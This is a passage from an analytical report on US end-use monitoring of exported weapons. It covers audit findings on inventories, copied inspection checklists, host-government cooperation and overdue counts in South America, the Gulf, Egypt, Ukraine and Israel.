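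The pandemic explains part of this. Four of the five offices said that travel restrictions had prevented inspections, and three had filed memorandums postponing their work. But Chile's office also missed routine checks in three of the four quarters of fiscal 2018, before the pandemic, because its staff weren't sure who was responsible for them. Other lapses couldn't be explained because, as with Blue Lantern, officials had moved on or retired, and their successors often didn't know why records were missing.

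### An inventory without the weapons

Colombia had the best record for punctual inventories, but the auditors' visits showed that an item could be recorded as inventoried without being where the database listed it. The database listed 274 enhanced items in the sample at three maintenance depots, and the American office had recorded all of them as inventoried. The auditors found only 97 there. Transfer documents showed that the Colombian forces had moved the other 177, or 65 percent, to other storage sites, and that the items came back to the depots only for maintenance or repair.

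The staff had relied on documents for the 177 items because fighting made it dangerous to visit some of the sites. The rules allow exceptions for safety, but only with a policy memorandum, and Southern Command, the regional military command, hadn't issued one. The staff may have been right not to travel, and the audit did not report that any of these items had been lost or diverted. But the staff had recorded a review of Colombian paperwork as a count of weapons, so anyone reading only the database would have thought that an American had seen them. GAO had criticized the same dependence on host-country records in 2000.

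### Copied checklists in Chile

In Chile, the inspector often went to the right site but didn't do the inspection. The inspector admitted to the auditors that he or she had copied earlier checklists and reassessed only the requirements a predecessor had marked as unmet. The inspector had also approved the perimeter fencing at a facility that had no fence. One checklist described a storage building as an arched, earth-covered structure of reinforced concrete, but the auditors found a square building with a metal roof and incomplete earth cover.

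At another facility, the auditors watched the inspector count 81 items, 80 of which contained a component with its own serial number. The inspector checked only a sample of the logbooks and hadn't brought the list of component numbers from the database. Chilean personnel had to explain what the component numbers were and where to find them. Yet the inspector had marked this requirement as met on earlier checklists.

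The auditors found incorrect assessments for 10 of the 14 storage facilities across the three countries, including two of the five in Brazil and four of the five in Colombia, so one negligent official can't account for all the problems. Some of the checklists were badly written. One line read "Reinforced Concrete/Arch-Type/Earth-Covered", which the inspector in Chile took to mean that any one of the three features was enough, when the building needed all of them. Others required a particular grade of steel door without explaining how to recognize it.

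DSCA's visit also missed the problems. In 2017, its team reported that the Air Force had certified two Chilean storage facilities, but neither DSCA nor the American office in Chile could show the auditors the certificates. The Air Force then issued temporary ones. When its inspectors visited, they found deficiencies that kept them from granting permanent certificates. DSCA had made no compliance visits to Brazil, Chile or Colombia between fiscal 2017 and the auditors' arrival. Southern Command tracked overdue work in a spreadsheet but didn't check whether staff had uploaded their checklists or filled them in accurately.

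The auditors did not set out to find misuse or diversion, so their figures don't show how many weapons the five countries lost.

### Recommendations and replies

DoD OIG made 17 recommendations. It asked DSCA to rewrite the ambiguous checklist lines, explain how to assess each requirement, and visit Brazil, Chile and Colombia within a year. It asked Southern Command to name the sites that were too dangerous to inspect and have its staff inspect all the others. It asked the Air Force to certify the two Chilean facilities. Southern Command and the Air Force agreed to everything it asked of them. DSCA said it planned to visit the three countries in fiscal 2026.

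Seven of the 12 recommendations to DSCA remained unresolved when the audit came out. DSCA had not answered one. It had agreed with four others, but the auditors considered its replies inadequate. It rejected the remaining two. One would have required regional commands to prepare alternative procedures for pandemics and natural disasters, but DSCA did not think its manual should cover "speculative or hypothetical scenarios". The auditors replied that the pandemic had been neither speculative nor hypothetical. The other asked DSCA to specify what the quarterly database reviews should include, which it refused to do, saying the manual already required the reviews.

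The current manual partly addresses both points, although it doesn't indicate whether the audit prompted the wording. Regional commands must ensure that their offices follow DSCA's alternative procedures during pandemics, natural disasters and travel restrictions. In their quarterly reviews, they must also verify that staff have attached security checklists to their inventories. This should expose missing checklists, like the 23 that the auditors counted, but not a checklist that an inspector had copied from the year before, because it would be in the database.

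## The Gulf states, Egypt and Lebanon: how far host governments cooperate

American inspectors abroad depend on the host government at almost every step. Its officers have to open the storeroom, bring out the items, produce the logbooks and answer the embassy's letters. GAO has examined how well governments cooperate in six Persian Gulf states and Egypt, all of which the United States wants to keep as partners. GAO has also reviewed Lebanon twice, but the evidence below comes from the Gulf and Egypt. It may not apply to Lebanon, where the army receives American weapons and the armed group Hezbollah also operates.

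### Inventories in the Gulf

GAO's *Persian Gulf* (2011) covers Bahrain, Kuwait, Oman, Qatar, Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates (UAE). The United States authorized about $22 billion in government sales to these six countries in fiscal years 2005 to 2009. Saudi Arabia and the UAE accounted for more than 88 percent of that, according to GAO, and both have since sought American AI chips. Diversion was a particular worry in the UAE because Congress had cited it as a transshipment point for illegal exports to Iran.

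GAO staff visited Saudi Arabia and the UAE, where they watched night vision devices and missiles being counted, and interviewed American officials in the other four countries by phone. They also analyzed Golden Sentry's database, which by August 2011 listed 14,367 delivered items that required enhanced monitoring. The host forces had disposed of 946 of these or fired them in training, and had lost 50 night vision devices and 13 anti-tank missiles. American staff had seen about 81 percent of the remaining 13,358.

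Nearly all the items the staff had not seen were night vision devices, mostly in Saudi Arabia, and the staff recorded them as deployed or otherwise unavailable. They had seen 76 percent of the night vision devices and almost 99 percent of the other items. Soldiers carry their goggles with them, while missiles mostly stay in a bunker, so the gap doesn't necessarily mean that the Saudis were hiding anything.

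American record-keeping was the weakest part of the monitoring. Five of the six Golden Sentry officials in the region told GAO that they used DSCA's security checklists only as a loose guide, and most didn't fill them in or keep them. Only one of the six kept records of routine monitoring. Without such records, the Defense Department couldn't show how well a Gulf government had guarded its missiles. The database also couldn't show whether staff had completed a country's past inventories on time.

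DSCA replied that every office had followed the policy in force at the time. That was true, because the agency had asked for these records only through newsletters, meetings and visits. In April 2012 it formally required them and told staff to keep them for five years. GAO closed its recommendation as implemented. But the 23 checklists that the Defense Department's inspector general later found missing in South America all date from after the new rule.

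### One device under two sets of rules

Of the items the Gulf states bought through both government and commercial sales, only night vision devices required enhanced monitoring in a government sale. They therefore allow an unusually direct comparison of Golden Sentry and Blue Lantern. The table shows how each program treated portable devices in the Gulf when GAO reviewed the programs.

| | Golden Sentry | Blue Lantern |
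|---|---|---|
| Serial numbers | Kept in a central database | Not compiled, though State could ask the exporter |
| Count after delivery | Every device | Only if officials selected the license and asked for a count |
| Later counts | Every year, for all newer devices and half of the older ones | None in fiscal years 2005 to 2010 |
| Portable thermal imagers | Enhanced monitoring | No checks by September 2011 |

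American officials monitored Saudi Arabia's older night vision devices more closely than its newer ones. In February and March 2011, American staff spent five weeks visiting 29 places to count more than 4,000 second-generation devices held by the Saudi Arabian National Guard. Saudi forces had bought thousands of devices of this type in the early 1990s. Since 2005, the State Department had approved licenses for more than 11,000 third-generation devices for the Saudi defense ministry, but it had no program for counting those every year.

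Exporters shipped 8,757 portable devices to Gulf states under 34 licenses that State approved in fiscal years 2005 to 2010. State checked nine of these licenses, which covered about a quarter of the devices, and did one of the nine checks before shipment. It checked none of the devices a second time.

Buyers had much the same duties under both programs: they had to store the devices securely, count them regularly and show their records to American officials on request. But Americans were less likely to come and inspect the more advanced devices, so an officer who wanted to sell some devices secretly would have run less risk with those.

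The State Department answered that it lacked the staff, in Washington and at the embassies, to check every export, and that some of the devices it licensed were large, fixed infrared units. GAO replied that it had compared only portable devices and had not asked for a check on every export. State and the Defense Department agreed to align their monitoring more closely. By April 2013, State was using similar standard conditions on its licenses and exchanging information with Defense, whose staff also joined some Blue Lantern outreach visits. GAO accepted these steps as implementation, although none of them is a yearly count by serial number.

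Meanwhile, the Defense Department narrowed the gap by counting fewer devices. From October 2011, it moved devices bought before 1991 to routine monitoring. Those bought between 1991 and 2000 would follow after at least one more inventory.

### Letters instead of visits

GAO also examined 13 post-shipment checks under Blue Lantern in the Gulf. It chose some at random and others because they were important or involved night vision devices, so its findings can't be generalized to all such checks. Officials visited the end user in only three. In most of the other ten, State had not asked for a visit, and the embassy only asked the host government to confirm that the goods had arrived.

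In one case, State did ask the embassy in the UAE to visit the armed forces, verify the serial numbers of a shipment of night vision devices and confirm that they were secure. Fourteen months later, the armed forces faxed the embassy to say that everything had arrived, but did not explain how they were using the devices. State told GAO that it had not requested a visit because written assurances were enough from a government with a good record, but GAO had the cable requesting one. Officials did visit end users and count equipment in Saudi Arabia and Qatar, so visits were possible in at least part of the region.

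Other checks failed because State requested them too late. It waited three years after one shipment of night vision devices to Qatar before requesting a check. By then the company that bought them had moved, and the embassy couldn't account for the devices. In Saudi Arabia, State began a check on 766 devices 18 months after the last of them had shipped. When an embassy official and GAO staff went to count them, they learned that the Saudis had issued them to units around the country. The Saudi defense ministry then made its own count, and by July 2011 it had confirmed in writing where 638 of them were. State said it had waited for the final shipment so that one check could cover all the devices, but it didn't explain the 18-month delay after that shipment.

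State rejected GAO's recommendation that embassy staff visit the end user whenever Washington requests a post-shipment check, arguing that a visit may not always be necessary, appropriate or feasible. In August 2016, GAO closed the recommendation as not implemented. State also initially rejected a recommendation to write guidance on when to request and close checks, but it eventually wrote the guidance. In it, State tells staff to start post-shipment checks "in a timely manner", which GAO considered sufficient.

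### Egypt's missiles and night vision devices

Between fiscal years 2011 and 2015, the United States allocated about $6.5 billion in security aid to Egypt, nearly all of it to buy American equipment and services. Egypt's equipment under enhanced monitoring consisted of Stinger missiles, Harpoon missiles and certain night vision devices. According to GAO's *Security Assistance* (2016), the American office in Cairo completed at least 98 percent of the required inventories in each of the first four years and all of them in 2015.

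GAO tested these results in June 2015 with a random sample of about a tenth of Egypt's Stingers. Its staff read the serial numbers of 95 percent of the sample, and Egyptian documents showed that the country's forces had fired or deployed the rest. Since the sample was random, the result is good evidence about all of Egypt's Stingers. The storage site had fences and bunkers that took three keys to open, but its alarms and cameras weren't working, which American officials blamed on a shortage of funds.

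Egypt was less open about its night vision devices. In February 2012, Egyptian officials kept a DSCA compliance team out of a site where Egypt stored many of the devices. In October 2014, they turned away staff who worked at the American office in Cairo. Both times they brought the devices to a central location, where the Americans could read the serial numbers. The Americans could confirm that Egypt still had the devices, but not how it guarded them.

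The Egyptians said they had gathered the devices for the Americans' convenience and safety, because military units were using them around the country, sometimes in dangerous places. The Americans offered to review the logbooks instead, to confirm that the devices had left the storeroom. The Egyptians didn't agree to that either, and the American official responsible didn't know why.

Egypt had accepted inspections in writing. Five of the six sale agreements for the devices included the right to inspect, and Egypt had agreed to observation of the remaining devices in a separate exchange of letters. In June 2012, four months after the first refusal, its defense ministry signed a control plan that opened the storage sites to American inspectors, but Egypt refused again two years later.

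In December 2014, DSCA moved 96 percent of the night vision devices that Egypt had received through government sales, including those at the closed site, from enhanced to routine monitoring. It was applying 2013 criteria that reserved enhanced monitoring for the most capable devices, and GAO does not suggest that the refusals influenced the decision. Because of the change, inspectors no longer needed to enter the site, and the complete inventories of 2015 covered far fewer devices than those of earlier years.

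GAO had also asked to count a sample of the devices still under enhanced monitoring. The Egyptians took its staff to a facility that held only devices DSCA had moved to routine monitoring, so GAO could not do the count. An American official thought the Egyptians might have misunderstood the request.

### Twelve checks on Egyptian buyers

The State Department ran 12 Blue Lantern checks in Egypt in fiscal years 2011 to 2015, all on government bodies. The checks took 134 days on average, and the department completed two of them within its own time limits. In one case, the buyers launched a satellite before the department had finished checking its components.

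Egypt was only partly to blame for these delays. Four of the checks were open in the second half of 2013, after the Egyptian military removed President Mohamed Morsi. Relations were tense, and the US embassy sent many of its staff home from July to November. Those four checks averaged 221 days, compared with 98 for the other eight. During a staff change in 2014, the embassy took 52 days just to contact the Egyptian government about another check.

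The Egyptian government answered all of State's questions in four checks, some in six and none in one. In the remaining check, the embassy never reported back to Washington. State closed five of the six partly answered checks as favorable. One of those five concerned night vision devices for the interior ministry, parts of which State suspected of human rights violations. Egypt had not said which branch would receive the devices or how it would secure them.

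State officials told GAO that they don't need an answer to every question if the answers address their main concerns. This is reasonable when the missing detail is minor, but less so in another of the five checks. Egypt did not say how its interior ministry had used rubber ball cartridges and smoke grenades it had already received, which is a central question after shipment. The officials who ran the checks in fiscal years 2013 to 2015 had never visited a site. State said that Egypt resisted such visits and that the program's guidance did not require them.

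### Refusal, delay, restricted areas and missing records

Al-Monitor's (2016) coverage of the Egypt review attributed the monitoring failures to Egyptian resistance, a lack of guidance from Washington and too few embassy staff. Only Egyptian resistance is a failure of host cooperation. The reviews of Egypt and the Gulf show four obstacles that call for different remedies.

| Obstacle | Example | Possible remedy |
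|---|---|---|
| Refusal | Egypt kept inspectors out of a night vision storage site | Pressure on the host, or another kind of evidence |
| Delay | Egypt took over eight months to answer questions about thermal imagers; State waited three years to ask about devices in Qatar | Earlier requests, deadlines and enough embassy staff |
| Restricted areas | Egypt said some of its devices were with units in unsafe places | Moving items to a safe site, or checking logbooks |
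| Missing records | Most American offices in the Gulf kept no completed security checklists | A written rule, and someone who enforces it |

More inspectors would shorten some delays, but they wouldn't have gained access to Egypt's storage site, and they wouldn't remove China's limits on Commerce Department visits. Pressure on the host wouldn't help when American records are missing. It can also be hard to tell why an inspector can't visit a site, because a host that doesn't want visitors can say that the area is dangerous, and sometimes it is, as in Ukraine during the war. Offering to check logbooks instead is a good test, because an honest host loses little by agreeing. Egypt didn't accept that offer, which makes its explanation less convincing but doesn't prove it false.

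### Was cooperation good enough?

These governments arguably cooperated well enough. Saudi Arabia let American staff visit 29 places in five weeks, and Egypt let them count its missiles every year. Egypt also brought out the night vision devices that the staff couldn't see in storage. The 63 recorded losses in the Gulf were less than half a percent of the enhanced items delivered there. DSCA told GAO that GAO's draft report confirmed that the program had "no major accountability gaps" for government sales in the region.

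The number of losses may be too low, however. In 2011 the database showed 50 lost night vision devices in the whole Gulf, but State had told Congress in 2007 that Kuwait alone had lost 115 bought through government sales. Kuwait may have found some of them since, or the database may have been incomplete. The figures also cover only government sales, and many of the newest devices were bought commercially.

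Egypt cooperated most when U.S. officials wanted to check whether an item still existed. It cooperated less when they asked more intrusive questions about how it secured or used its equipment. State Department officials said Egypt regarded some questions about its purchases as a possible infringement of its sovereignty.

### Leverage over a valued partner

The United States used its leverage most clearly to get a written security plan from Saudi Arabia. Within 30 days of accepting a government sale of night vision devices, a country must submit a plan for securing and counting them. The Saudi defense ministry had not done so, and in February 2011 the Defense Department stopped considering sales of the devices to it. The department received the plan in May and began considering sales again.

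The UAE took longer. Its military had bought more than 300 devices since 2008 without a plan covering most of its forces. DSCA asked about the plan in May 2010 and still didn't have it in October 2011, when it warned the UAE that failing to provide it by the end of the year might hurt future sales. The UAE missed that deadline but signed a plan on March 13, 2012, according to GAO. The threats to both countries concerned one product and one document, so the United States would have lost little by carrying them out.

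Egypt received about $1.3 billion a year in US security aid, but the aid was hard to withhold, which limited Washington's influence. American officials valued Egypt's help against terrorism and its permission for military flights, and US Navy ships got faster passage through the Suez Canal. All the military aid paid for weapons and services from American defense contractors, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Egypt* (2015), so cutting it would have hurt them too. Egypt could also buy elsewhere. The Congressional Research Service's *Egypt* (2016) notes that Russia and France had supplied it with major weapons, including fighter aircraft and helicopter carriers.

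The United States suspended some aid in October 2013, partly because of human rights abuses by Egyptian forces. In March 2015 it announced that it would resume the aid for reasons of national security. Two months later, the Secretary of State waived, on national security grounds, the democracy conditions that Congress had attached to that year's aid. GAO's *Egypt* (2015) found that overall assistance had stayed roughly constant since fiscal 2009. The second refusal at the storage site came during the suspension, when the United States was already using aid to press Egypt over other matters.

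A narrower threat, like those to Saudi Arabia and the UAE, might have been more suitable. GAO reports that a senior American official asked the Egyptians to open the site, but it mentions no threat to stop selling Egypt night vision devices. Such a threat might have failed, since admitting foreign inspectors to a military site is a bigger concession than writing a plan. American officials were also wary of adding to the friction. For example, the embassy had stopped proposing Egyptians for some counterterrorism training because relations might suffer if the candidates failed human rights vetting.

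State relied on persuasion to get host governments to cooperate with Blue Lantern, and it was slow to try this in Egypt. It can send officials abroad to explain the program to host governments, but it had made no such visit to Egypt since 2008. Egypt met three of the six criteria for a visit, including a high share of unfavorable checks (36 percent in fiscal years 2011 to 2014, compared with 21 percent worldwide). State said it ran few checks in Egypt and had given other countries priority. After GAO recommended that State use its outreach programs, State officials went to Egypt in the fall of 2016 and met government officials, embassy staff and companies.

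GAO closed that recommendation as implemented because the visit had taken place, but it did not report whether Egypt's answers became faster or more complete. It has also closed as implemented the review's other five recommendations, which all concerned human rights vetting. None of the six dealt with access to the storage site.

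## Ukraine and Israel: inventories during war

Egypt kept American inspectors out of a storage site, but in a war, inspectors may be unable to reach the weapons even if the host government wants to help. Golden Sentry normally has an American read every serial number once a year, which works only if the weapons stay in storerooms and the roads to them are safe. After Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022 and Hamas attacked Israel in October 2023, the Defense Department fell far behind on its inventories in both countries.

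### Ukraine's first year of war

Before 2022, Ukraine had few sensitive American weapons. The United States began supplying night vision devices in 2014, and in 2018 it announced the sale of 210 Javelin anti-tank missiles and their launch units for about $47 million.

On February 12, 2022, the State Department ordered most staff at the U.S. embassy in Kyiv to leave. Six days later, the regional military command suspended monitoring visits and asked Ukrainian officials to inspect and document the weapons themselves, according to the DoD Office of Inspector General's *Evaluation of the DoD's Enhanced End-Use Monitoring of Defense Articles* (2024). By the end of June, the United States and its allies had sent thousands more items that required enhanced monitoring, and American staff had counted few of them. In October 2022, the Inspector General's office reported that the DoD had too few people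 in Ukraine to monitor the weapons as its policy required.

Many of the weapons traveled through logistics hubs in Poland. In July 2022, the security cooperation organization for Ukraine moved more staff there to count items before the Ukrainians took them. Counting there made sense because the weapons were still in American hands and far from the fighting. But the hubs were some distance apart, and in March 2023 the organization had only one American employee and three locally hired staff there. Inside Ukraine, an official had resumed a few inventories in safer areas around May 2022. By February 2023, the organization was aiming for about two a month.

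### What was overdue

By June 2, 2023, Ukraine had received enhanced items worth at least $1.699 billion. The Defense Department redacted the number of items in the public report, but Burrow (2024), in *US Improperly Tracks Nearly $2 Billion in Weapons for Ukraine*, cites a New York Times figure of nearly 40,000. Items worth $1.005 billion, or 59 percent of the total value, were overdue for an inventory.

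By number, 60 percent of the items were overdue, or roughly 24,000. The two shares could easily have differed more, because prices vary so much. An AMRAAM air-to-air missile costs about as much as 32 night vision devices.

The department's database marks an item as "delinquent", meaning overdue, if nobody has recorded a first inventory within 90 days of the item entering the database, or another within 365 days of the last one. The delinquency figure therefore shows how old the records are. A stolen weapon would eventually become overdue, but so would many others, and the DoD Office of Inspector General found several harmless explanations for overdue inventories.

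Many of the missing weapons had been used. Ukrainian forces reported how many missiles they had fired but not the serial numbers, so the Americans couldn't tell which entries to close. An American official said the database listed thousands of used weapons as active and overdue. Other weapons had been inventoried recently, but nobody had entered the results. In February 2023, the American office was tracking thousands of Ukrainian counts that were not yet in the database.

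The software also set some due dates wrongly. In the evaluators' sample of 174 items that had entered the database since October 2022, 73 had an incorrect date for the next inventory. Eight AMRAAMs had the same last inventory date, but the database listed 364 days until the next count for five and 461 days for three. GAO had reported the due-date problem in 2019.

These errors made some items look overdue when they were not. Other errors left weapons out of the figure, because it counted only items in the database. In February 2023, the database lacked more than half of the Stinger gripstocks that Ukraine had received. A gripstock is the reusable handle and trigger that a soldier attaches to a missile tube. The Army had emailed the serial numbers of some gripstocks to DSCA in March 2022, but DSCA staff overlooked the email for 14 months. The Air Force's AMRAAM office had sent no serial numbers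 during the invasion because it didn't know it had to.

Weapons from allies caused a similar problem. The State Department had allowed 14 countries to pass American weapons on to Ukraine, but it did not always inform DSCA or the office in Kyiv. A Stinger could therefore be in Ukraine while the database still listed it in the donor country.

### Launch units and losses

Gripstocks and Javelin launch units are the most useful items for judging how serious the backlog was. A missing missile has probably been fired, but soldiers reuse gripstocks and launch units, so most should still exist. The evaluators randomly sampled 129 of these items that had entered the database before October 2022. By March 20, 2023, nobody had counted 121 of them, including all 68 gripstocks.

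Some of these items had probably been destroyed in combat, but Ukraine's loss reports were too late and too few to show how many. Ukraine had agreed to report a loss within four days of learning of it. Between October 2022 and mid-February 2023, it sent five reports covering 44 night vision devices, on average about 246 days after the loss. American officials attributed the delays to intense fighting and to Ukrainian rules on classifying combat losses. A revised agreement in November 2023 relaxed the requirement to at least one report a quarter and particularly emphasized launch units and gripstocks.

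The acting Under Secretary of Defense for Policy objected to the evaluation's conclusions. The under secretary argued that the United States could reasonably conclude that Ukraine was complying with its promises on use, transfer and security, and that a perfect, up-to-the-minute inventory was not practicable in a war. Section 40A gives this argument some support, since it requires monitoring only "to the extent practicable". But the war does not explain why the due dates were still wrong more than three years after GAO reported the problem, and reading the Army's email was practicable even during the war.

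The evaluators left the question of whether anyone had diverted weapons to the office's criminal investigators, but they warned that a large backlog may increase the risk of theft or diversion. In February 2023, Colin Kahl, then a senior Defense Department official, told lawmakers that the department saw no evidence of "systemic diversion", according to Breaking Defense's *Pentagon watchdog raps 'delinquent' tracking of over $1B in high-tech weapons*. He added that there would always be things it did not see. His statement is less reassuring because 87 percent of the items were overdue for inventory that month.

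### Letting Ukraine count its own weapons

On December 20, 2022, DSCA changed its manual to let partner forces count enhanced items in hostile areas when it is too dangerous for Americans to visit. American staff should still count every item before it enters the hostile area, if conditions allow. The partner then reports the results of its own inventories, and the American office updates the database from the partner's records.

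Ukraine and the American office had agreed the month before that Ukrainian forces would count their night vision devices twice a year and all other enhanced items every quarter. Both counts are more frequent than the yearly American inventory.

Self-reporting by Ukrainian forces more than doubled the share of items counted in the sample of 174 recent items, from 36 percent to 78 percent. Americans had counted 27 percent in the neighboring country and 9 percent in Ukraine. Ukrainian forces had counted 42 percent, and nobody had counted the remaining 22 percent.

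It is harder to tell whether the Ukrainian counts were accurate. GAO's *Ukraine* (2024), based partly on visits to delivery sites in Poland and Germany, found that the Defense Department had never formally assessed how well its modified monitoring worked, and recommended that it do so. It also found that officials sometimes recorded weapons as delivered weeks before they arrived, although the department uses delivery records as a starting point for monitoring. The department agreed with five of GAO's eight recommendations, partly agreed with two, and rejected one that asked for clearer guidance on recording alleged violations.

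Self-reporting requires the United States to trust the people it is monitoring. It relies on Ukrainian soldiers to read the number on each weapon instead of copying it from last quarter's list, and on officers to report a missing launch unit even when they might be blamed for it. Ukraine's army as a whole had good reason to be honest, because it depended on further American deliveries. But a dishonest supply officer could profit from a theft that harmed the army, and might also fill in the inventory himself.

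An American count at the border reduces how much the United States must trust Ukraine's reports. It establishes exactly which items Ukraine received, so an officer can't later claim that a launch unit never arrived, but it can't show what happened to the items afterwards. To check that, Americans could recount a random sample of the items Ukraine had reported as present. If Ukraine reported 10,000 items and 100 were missing, an inspector who looked for 300 items chosen at random would have about a 95 percent chance of discovering that at least one was missing.

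Many of the 300 would be at the front, where the inspector couldn't go. The inspector could check only weapons in safe depots, but that would be much less informative, since a weapon in a guarded depot is probably less likely to go missing than one that has passed through several units. GAO describes counts by partner countries as a complement to direct American observation, and these counts are more trustworthy when Americans can still check some of them.

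### Barcode scanners

DSCA also gave American and Ukrainian staff handheld barcode scanners, which it had tested in another country in 2021 but never used on a large scale. In September 2022, it trained 10 people to use them. Before that, staff recorded inventories by hand on paper receipts. Ukrainian forces had 10 scanners at depots around the country but none at the front, where soldiers were using and losing the weapons.

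The scanners sped up the work in the depot, but DSCA's help desk became the bottleneck. The American office could enter only one item at a time in the database, so it relied on the help desk to upload scans in bulk. Help desk staff first had to remove duplicates and errors, and ask the military departments about weapons that were not in the database. This could take two weeks in March 2023, but took about two days by June. Scans of 14 of the 174 sampled items were missing from the database.

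The inspector general's samples can't isolate the scanners' effect. Of the sampled items that entered the database after the scanners arrived, 78 percent had been counted, compared with 6 percent of the durable items that entered it before. But the earlier items had arrived when the embassy was closed or the hubs had few staff, and they were all launch units and gripstocks, while the later sample included missiles and night vision devices. Ukraine also began to count its own weapons at about the time it received the scanners.

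Elsewhere, 11 of the 13 American security cooperation organizations interviewed for the DoD Office of Inspector General's *The DoD Should Analyze the Use of Barcode Scanners for Conducting Inventories* (2024) thought that scanners could make inventories more efficient. This was their opinion, not the result of a timed trial. Staff also reported inaccurate scans, missing or illegible barcodes, trouble in bad weather and storage sites that banned the devices. They considered the scanners most useful in peacetime and in climate-controlled buildings.

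A scanner also reads only a label. It prevents copying errors, but it can't verify that the label is on a real weapon. It also couldn't have detected the replica servers in the alleged Super Micro scheme.

### From 87 percent overdue to 12 percent

The backlog shrank quickly even though the war continued and weapons kept arriving. The table gives the share of items that were overdue, by number, and what the inspector general reported about staffing at each stage.

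| Date | Staffing | Items overdue |
|---|---|---|
| February–June 2022 | Most embassy staff evacuated; one official resumed a few counts around May | No figure |
| July 2022 | More staff at the hubs in Poland | No figure |
| February–March 2023 | One American and three local staff at the hubs; about two inventories a month planned in Ukraine | 87% (February 10) |
| June–July 2023 | Inspector general urged that other American personnel at the hubs help with counts | 60% (June 2), 56% (July 12) |
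| May 2024 | Trained personnel and standard procedures at the hubs | 12% |

By May 2024, the value of items in Ukraine subject to enhanced monitoring had risen to $2.61 billion, but only $200 million of that was overdue for inventory, down from $1 billion a year earlier. The DoD Office of Inspector General's *Follow-up Evaluation of Enhanced End-Use Monitoring of Defense Articles Provided to Ukraine* (2024) attributes the drop to Ukrainian self-reporting and better procedures in the American office. The military departments were also sending more serial numbers before shipment. The Intercept's *The State Department Isn't Telling Congress When U.S. Weapons Fall* also mentions more staff but gives no numbers.

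Ukrainian counts and the clearing of the help desk's backlog are more likely explanations for the first part of the improvement than extra staff at the hubs. The inspector general recommended on June 28, 2023, that other American personnel there help with the counting, but the recommendation was still open that November, and by then the overdue share had already fallen by about 30 percentage points.

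The fall in the overdue share from 87 to 12 percent also overstates how much more Americans knew firsthand about the weapons. Under the old rules, American staff had to count an item themselves to bring it up to date, but under the new rules a Ukrainian report was enough. From October 2023, Ukraine also sent lists of used weapons about once a quarter, so the Americans could remove those items from the active list. Removing them corrected the records, but it also lowered the overdue share without anyone inspecting another weapon.

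Still, the better records let the two sides compare Ukraine's inventories with the American database and find discrepancies. They could not have done this earlier, when the database was missing so many weapons and still listed thousands that Ukraine had fired.

In the follow-up, 30 percent of the weapons donated by allies still had no inventory data. The evaluators said this was because the State and Defense Departments had no agreement on notifying the American offices in the donor country and in Ukraine about each transfer. Such an agreement would require no travel in Ukraine, and DSCA said it would support State in developing one.

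### Israel after October 2023

In December 2025, the DoD Office of Inspector General published a similar review, *Audit of DoD's Enhanced End-Use Monitoring in Israel*. The public version does not identify the weapons. According to the Dayton Daily News, 44 percent of the items under enhanced monitoring that were available for inspection had up-to-date reviews in November 2024, down from 69 percent before the war. Reviews of the other 56 percent were more than 30 days overdue.

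These percentages cover only items available for inspection, which should exclude any that Israel had deployed or fired. The American office was supposed to track those separately, but its records of them were inaccurate. This makes the 44 percent less certain too, because the auditors may have counted a deployed weapon as available and overdue if the database still listed it as being in storage.

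The office blamed changes in the operational environment for its late inspections and outdated records. The Jerusalem Post lists State Department travel restrictions, the changing security situation and staff shortages among the causes. It adds that Israel had already deployed much of the equipment. The office did continue some monitoring, including recording Israeli reports of weapons fired in combat.

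Nobody above the office noticed the problem or stepped in. Central Command, the regional military command, and DSCA could each have discovered it by inspecting or assessing the office, but neither did so during the period. The inspector general had already suggested guidance for remote inspections of such offices after similar trouble in Iraq. In August 2025, the DoD Office of Inspector General found that Central Command had also not given the military services enough guidance on counting a separate inventory, the American-owned weapons stockpile in Israel, and had not checked whether they followed the rules.

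The December audit made four recommendations, one of which the department blacked out completely. The auditors closed another after the American office updated the status of the deployed weapons. Central Command agreed to inspect the office in person or remotely in fiscal 2026, and DSCA agreed to a compliance visit or a remote assessment in 2026.

### Overdue is not missing

An overdue inventory means that the required check is not on record. The weapon may be in its usual storeroom, at the front or already fired, so the missing record is not evidence of diversion. However, a backlog could let a theft go unnoticed for longer.

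Press accounts of both countries often blurred this distinction. Military Times reported that the department "maintained records for only 44%" of the enhanced items in Israel, and The Jerusalem Post used similar words. But an item with a late inspection still has a record, which is how the auditors knew the inspection was late. *US Improperly Tracked Over Half of US Military Aid for Israel* (Anzalone, 2025) applied the 56 percent to all military aid. The $13.4 billion in many stories was the value of all American military support, while the percentages covered only enhanced items available for inspection.

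The coverage of Ukraine had similar mistakes. Burrow's headline referred to nearly $2 billion, which is close to the value of all the enhanced items and almost twice the value of the overdue ones. Her article also gave the overdue share as 69 percent instead of 59. Breaking Defense reported the figures correctly and noted that the enhanced items were a small part of the more than $44 billion in security assistance to Ukraine. The Jerusalem Post wrote that incomplete monitoring did not mean Israel had misused any weapons.

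### War, staffing and supervision

The two countries' figures are not directly comparable. Ukraine's 87 percent included thousands of missiles that its forces had already fired, while Israel's 56 percent was supposed to exclude fired weapons and covered only items at least 30 days late.

In Israel, 31 percent of the available items lacked an up-to-date review before the war and 56 percent lacked one in November 2024, so the war can account for at most 25 percentage points of the later figure. The South American audit had found that late inventories were common in peaceful countries too.

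The war was the main reason that monitoring in Ukraine collapsed in early 2022. The embassy had closed, and it would have been unreasonable to send inspectors to the front to read serial numbers. But by May 2024, with the war still going on, only 12 percent of items were overdue. Much of the backlog in early 2023 therefore came from problems that the Defense Department could fix, such as missing serial numbers, slow data entry and the lack of a procedure for partner counts during the first ten months.

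Staffing affected monitoring in both Israel and Ukraine, but the audits can't show how much. In Israel, staff shortages coincided with travel restrictions, and extra inspectors would have been of little use while they couldn't travel. They would have helped more at the Polish hubs, where a few people had to count the weapons arriving for the entire war in Ukraine.

Poor supervision allowed the backlog in Israel to last, although it did not cause the road closures. By October 2023, DSCA's rules for monitoring in hostile areas were ten months old, and the agency had seen in Ukraine how quickly inventories could fall behind. Staff at DSCA and Central Command could have looked up the overdue inspections in the database from the United States.

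## Central America and the unreported violations: what happens after a problem is found

The overdue inspections in Israel were on record, but nobody above the local office acted on them. In Guatemala, American officials learned that the government was misusing vehicles the United States had supplied. They responded but recorded few of the allegations and never opened an official investigation. GAO's *Northern Triangle* (2022) describes the Guatemalan cases in a review of Guatemala, El Salvador and Honduras, which together received more than $66 million in American security assistance in fiscal years 2017 to 2021.

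### Jeeps outside the embassy

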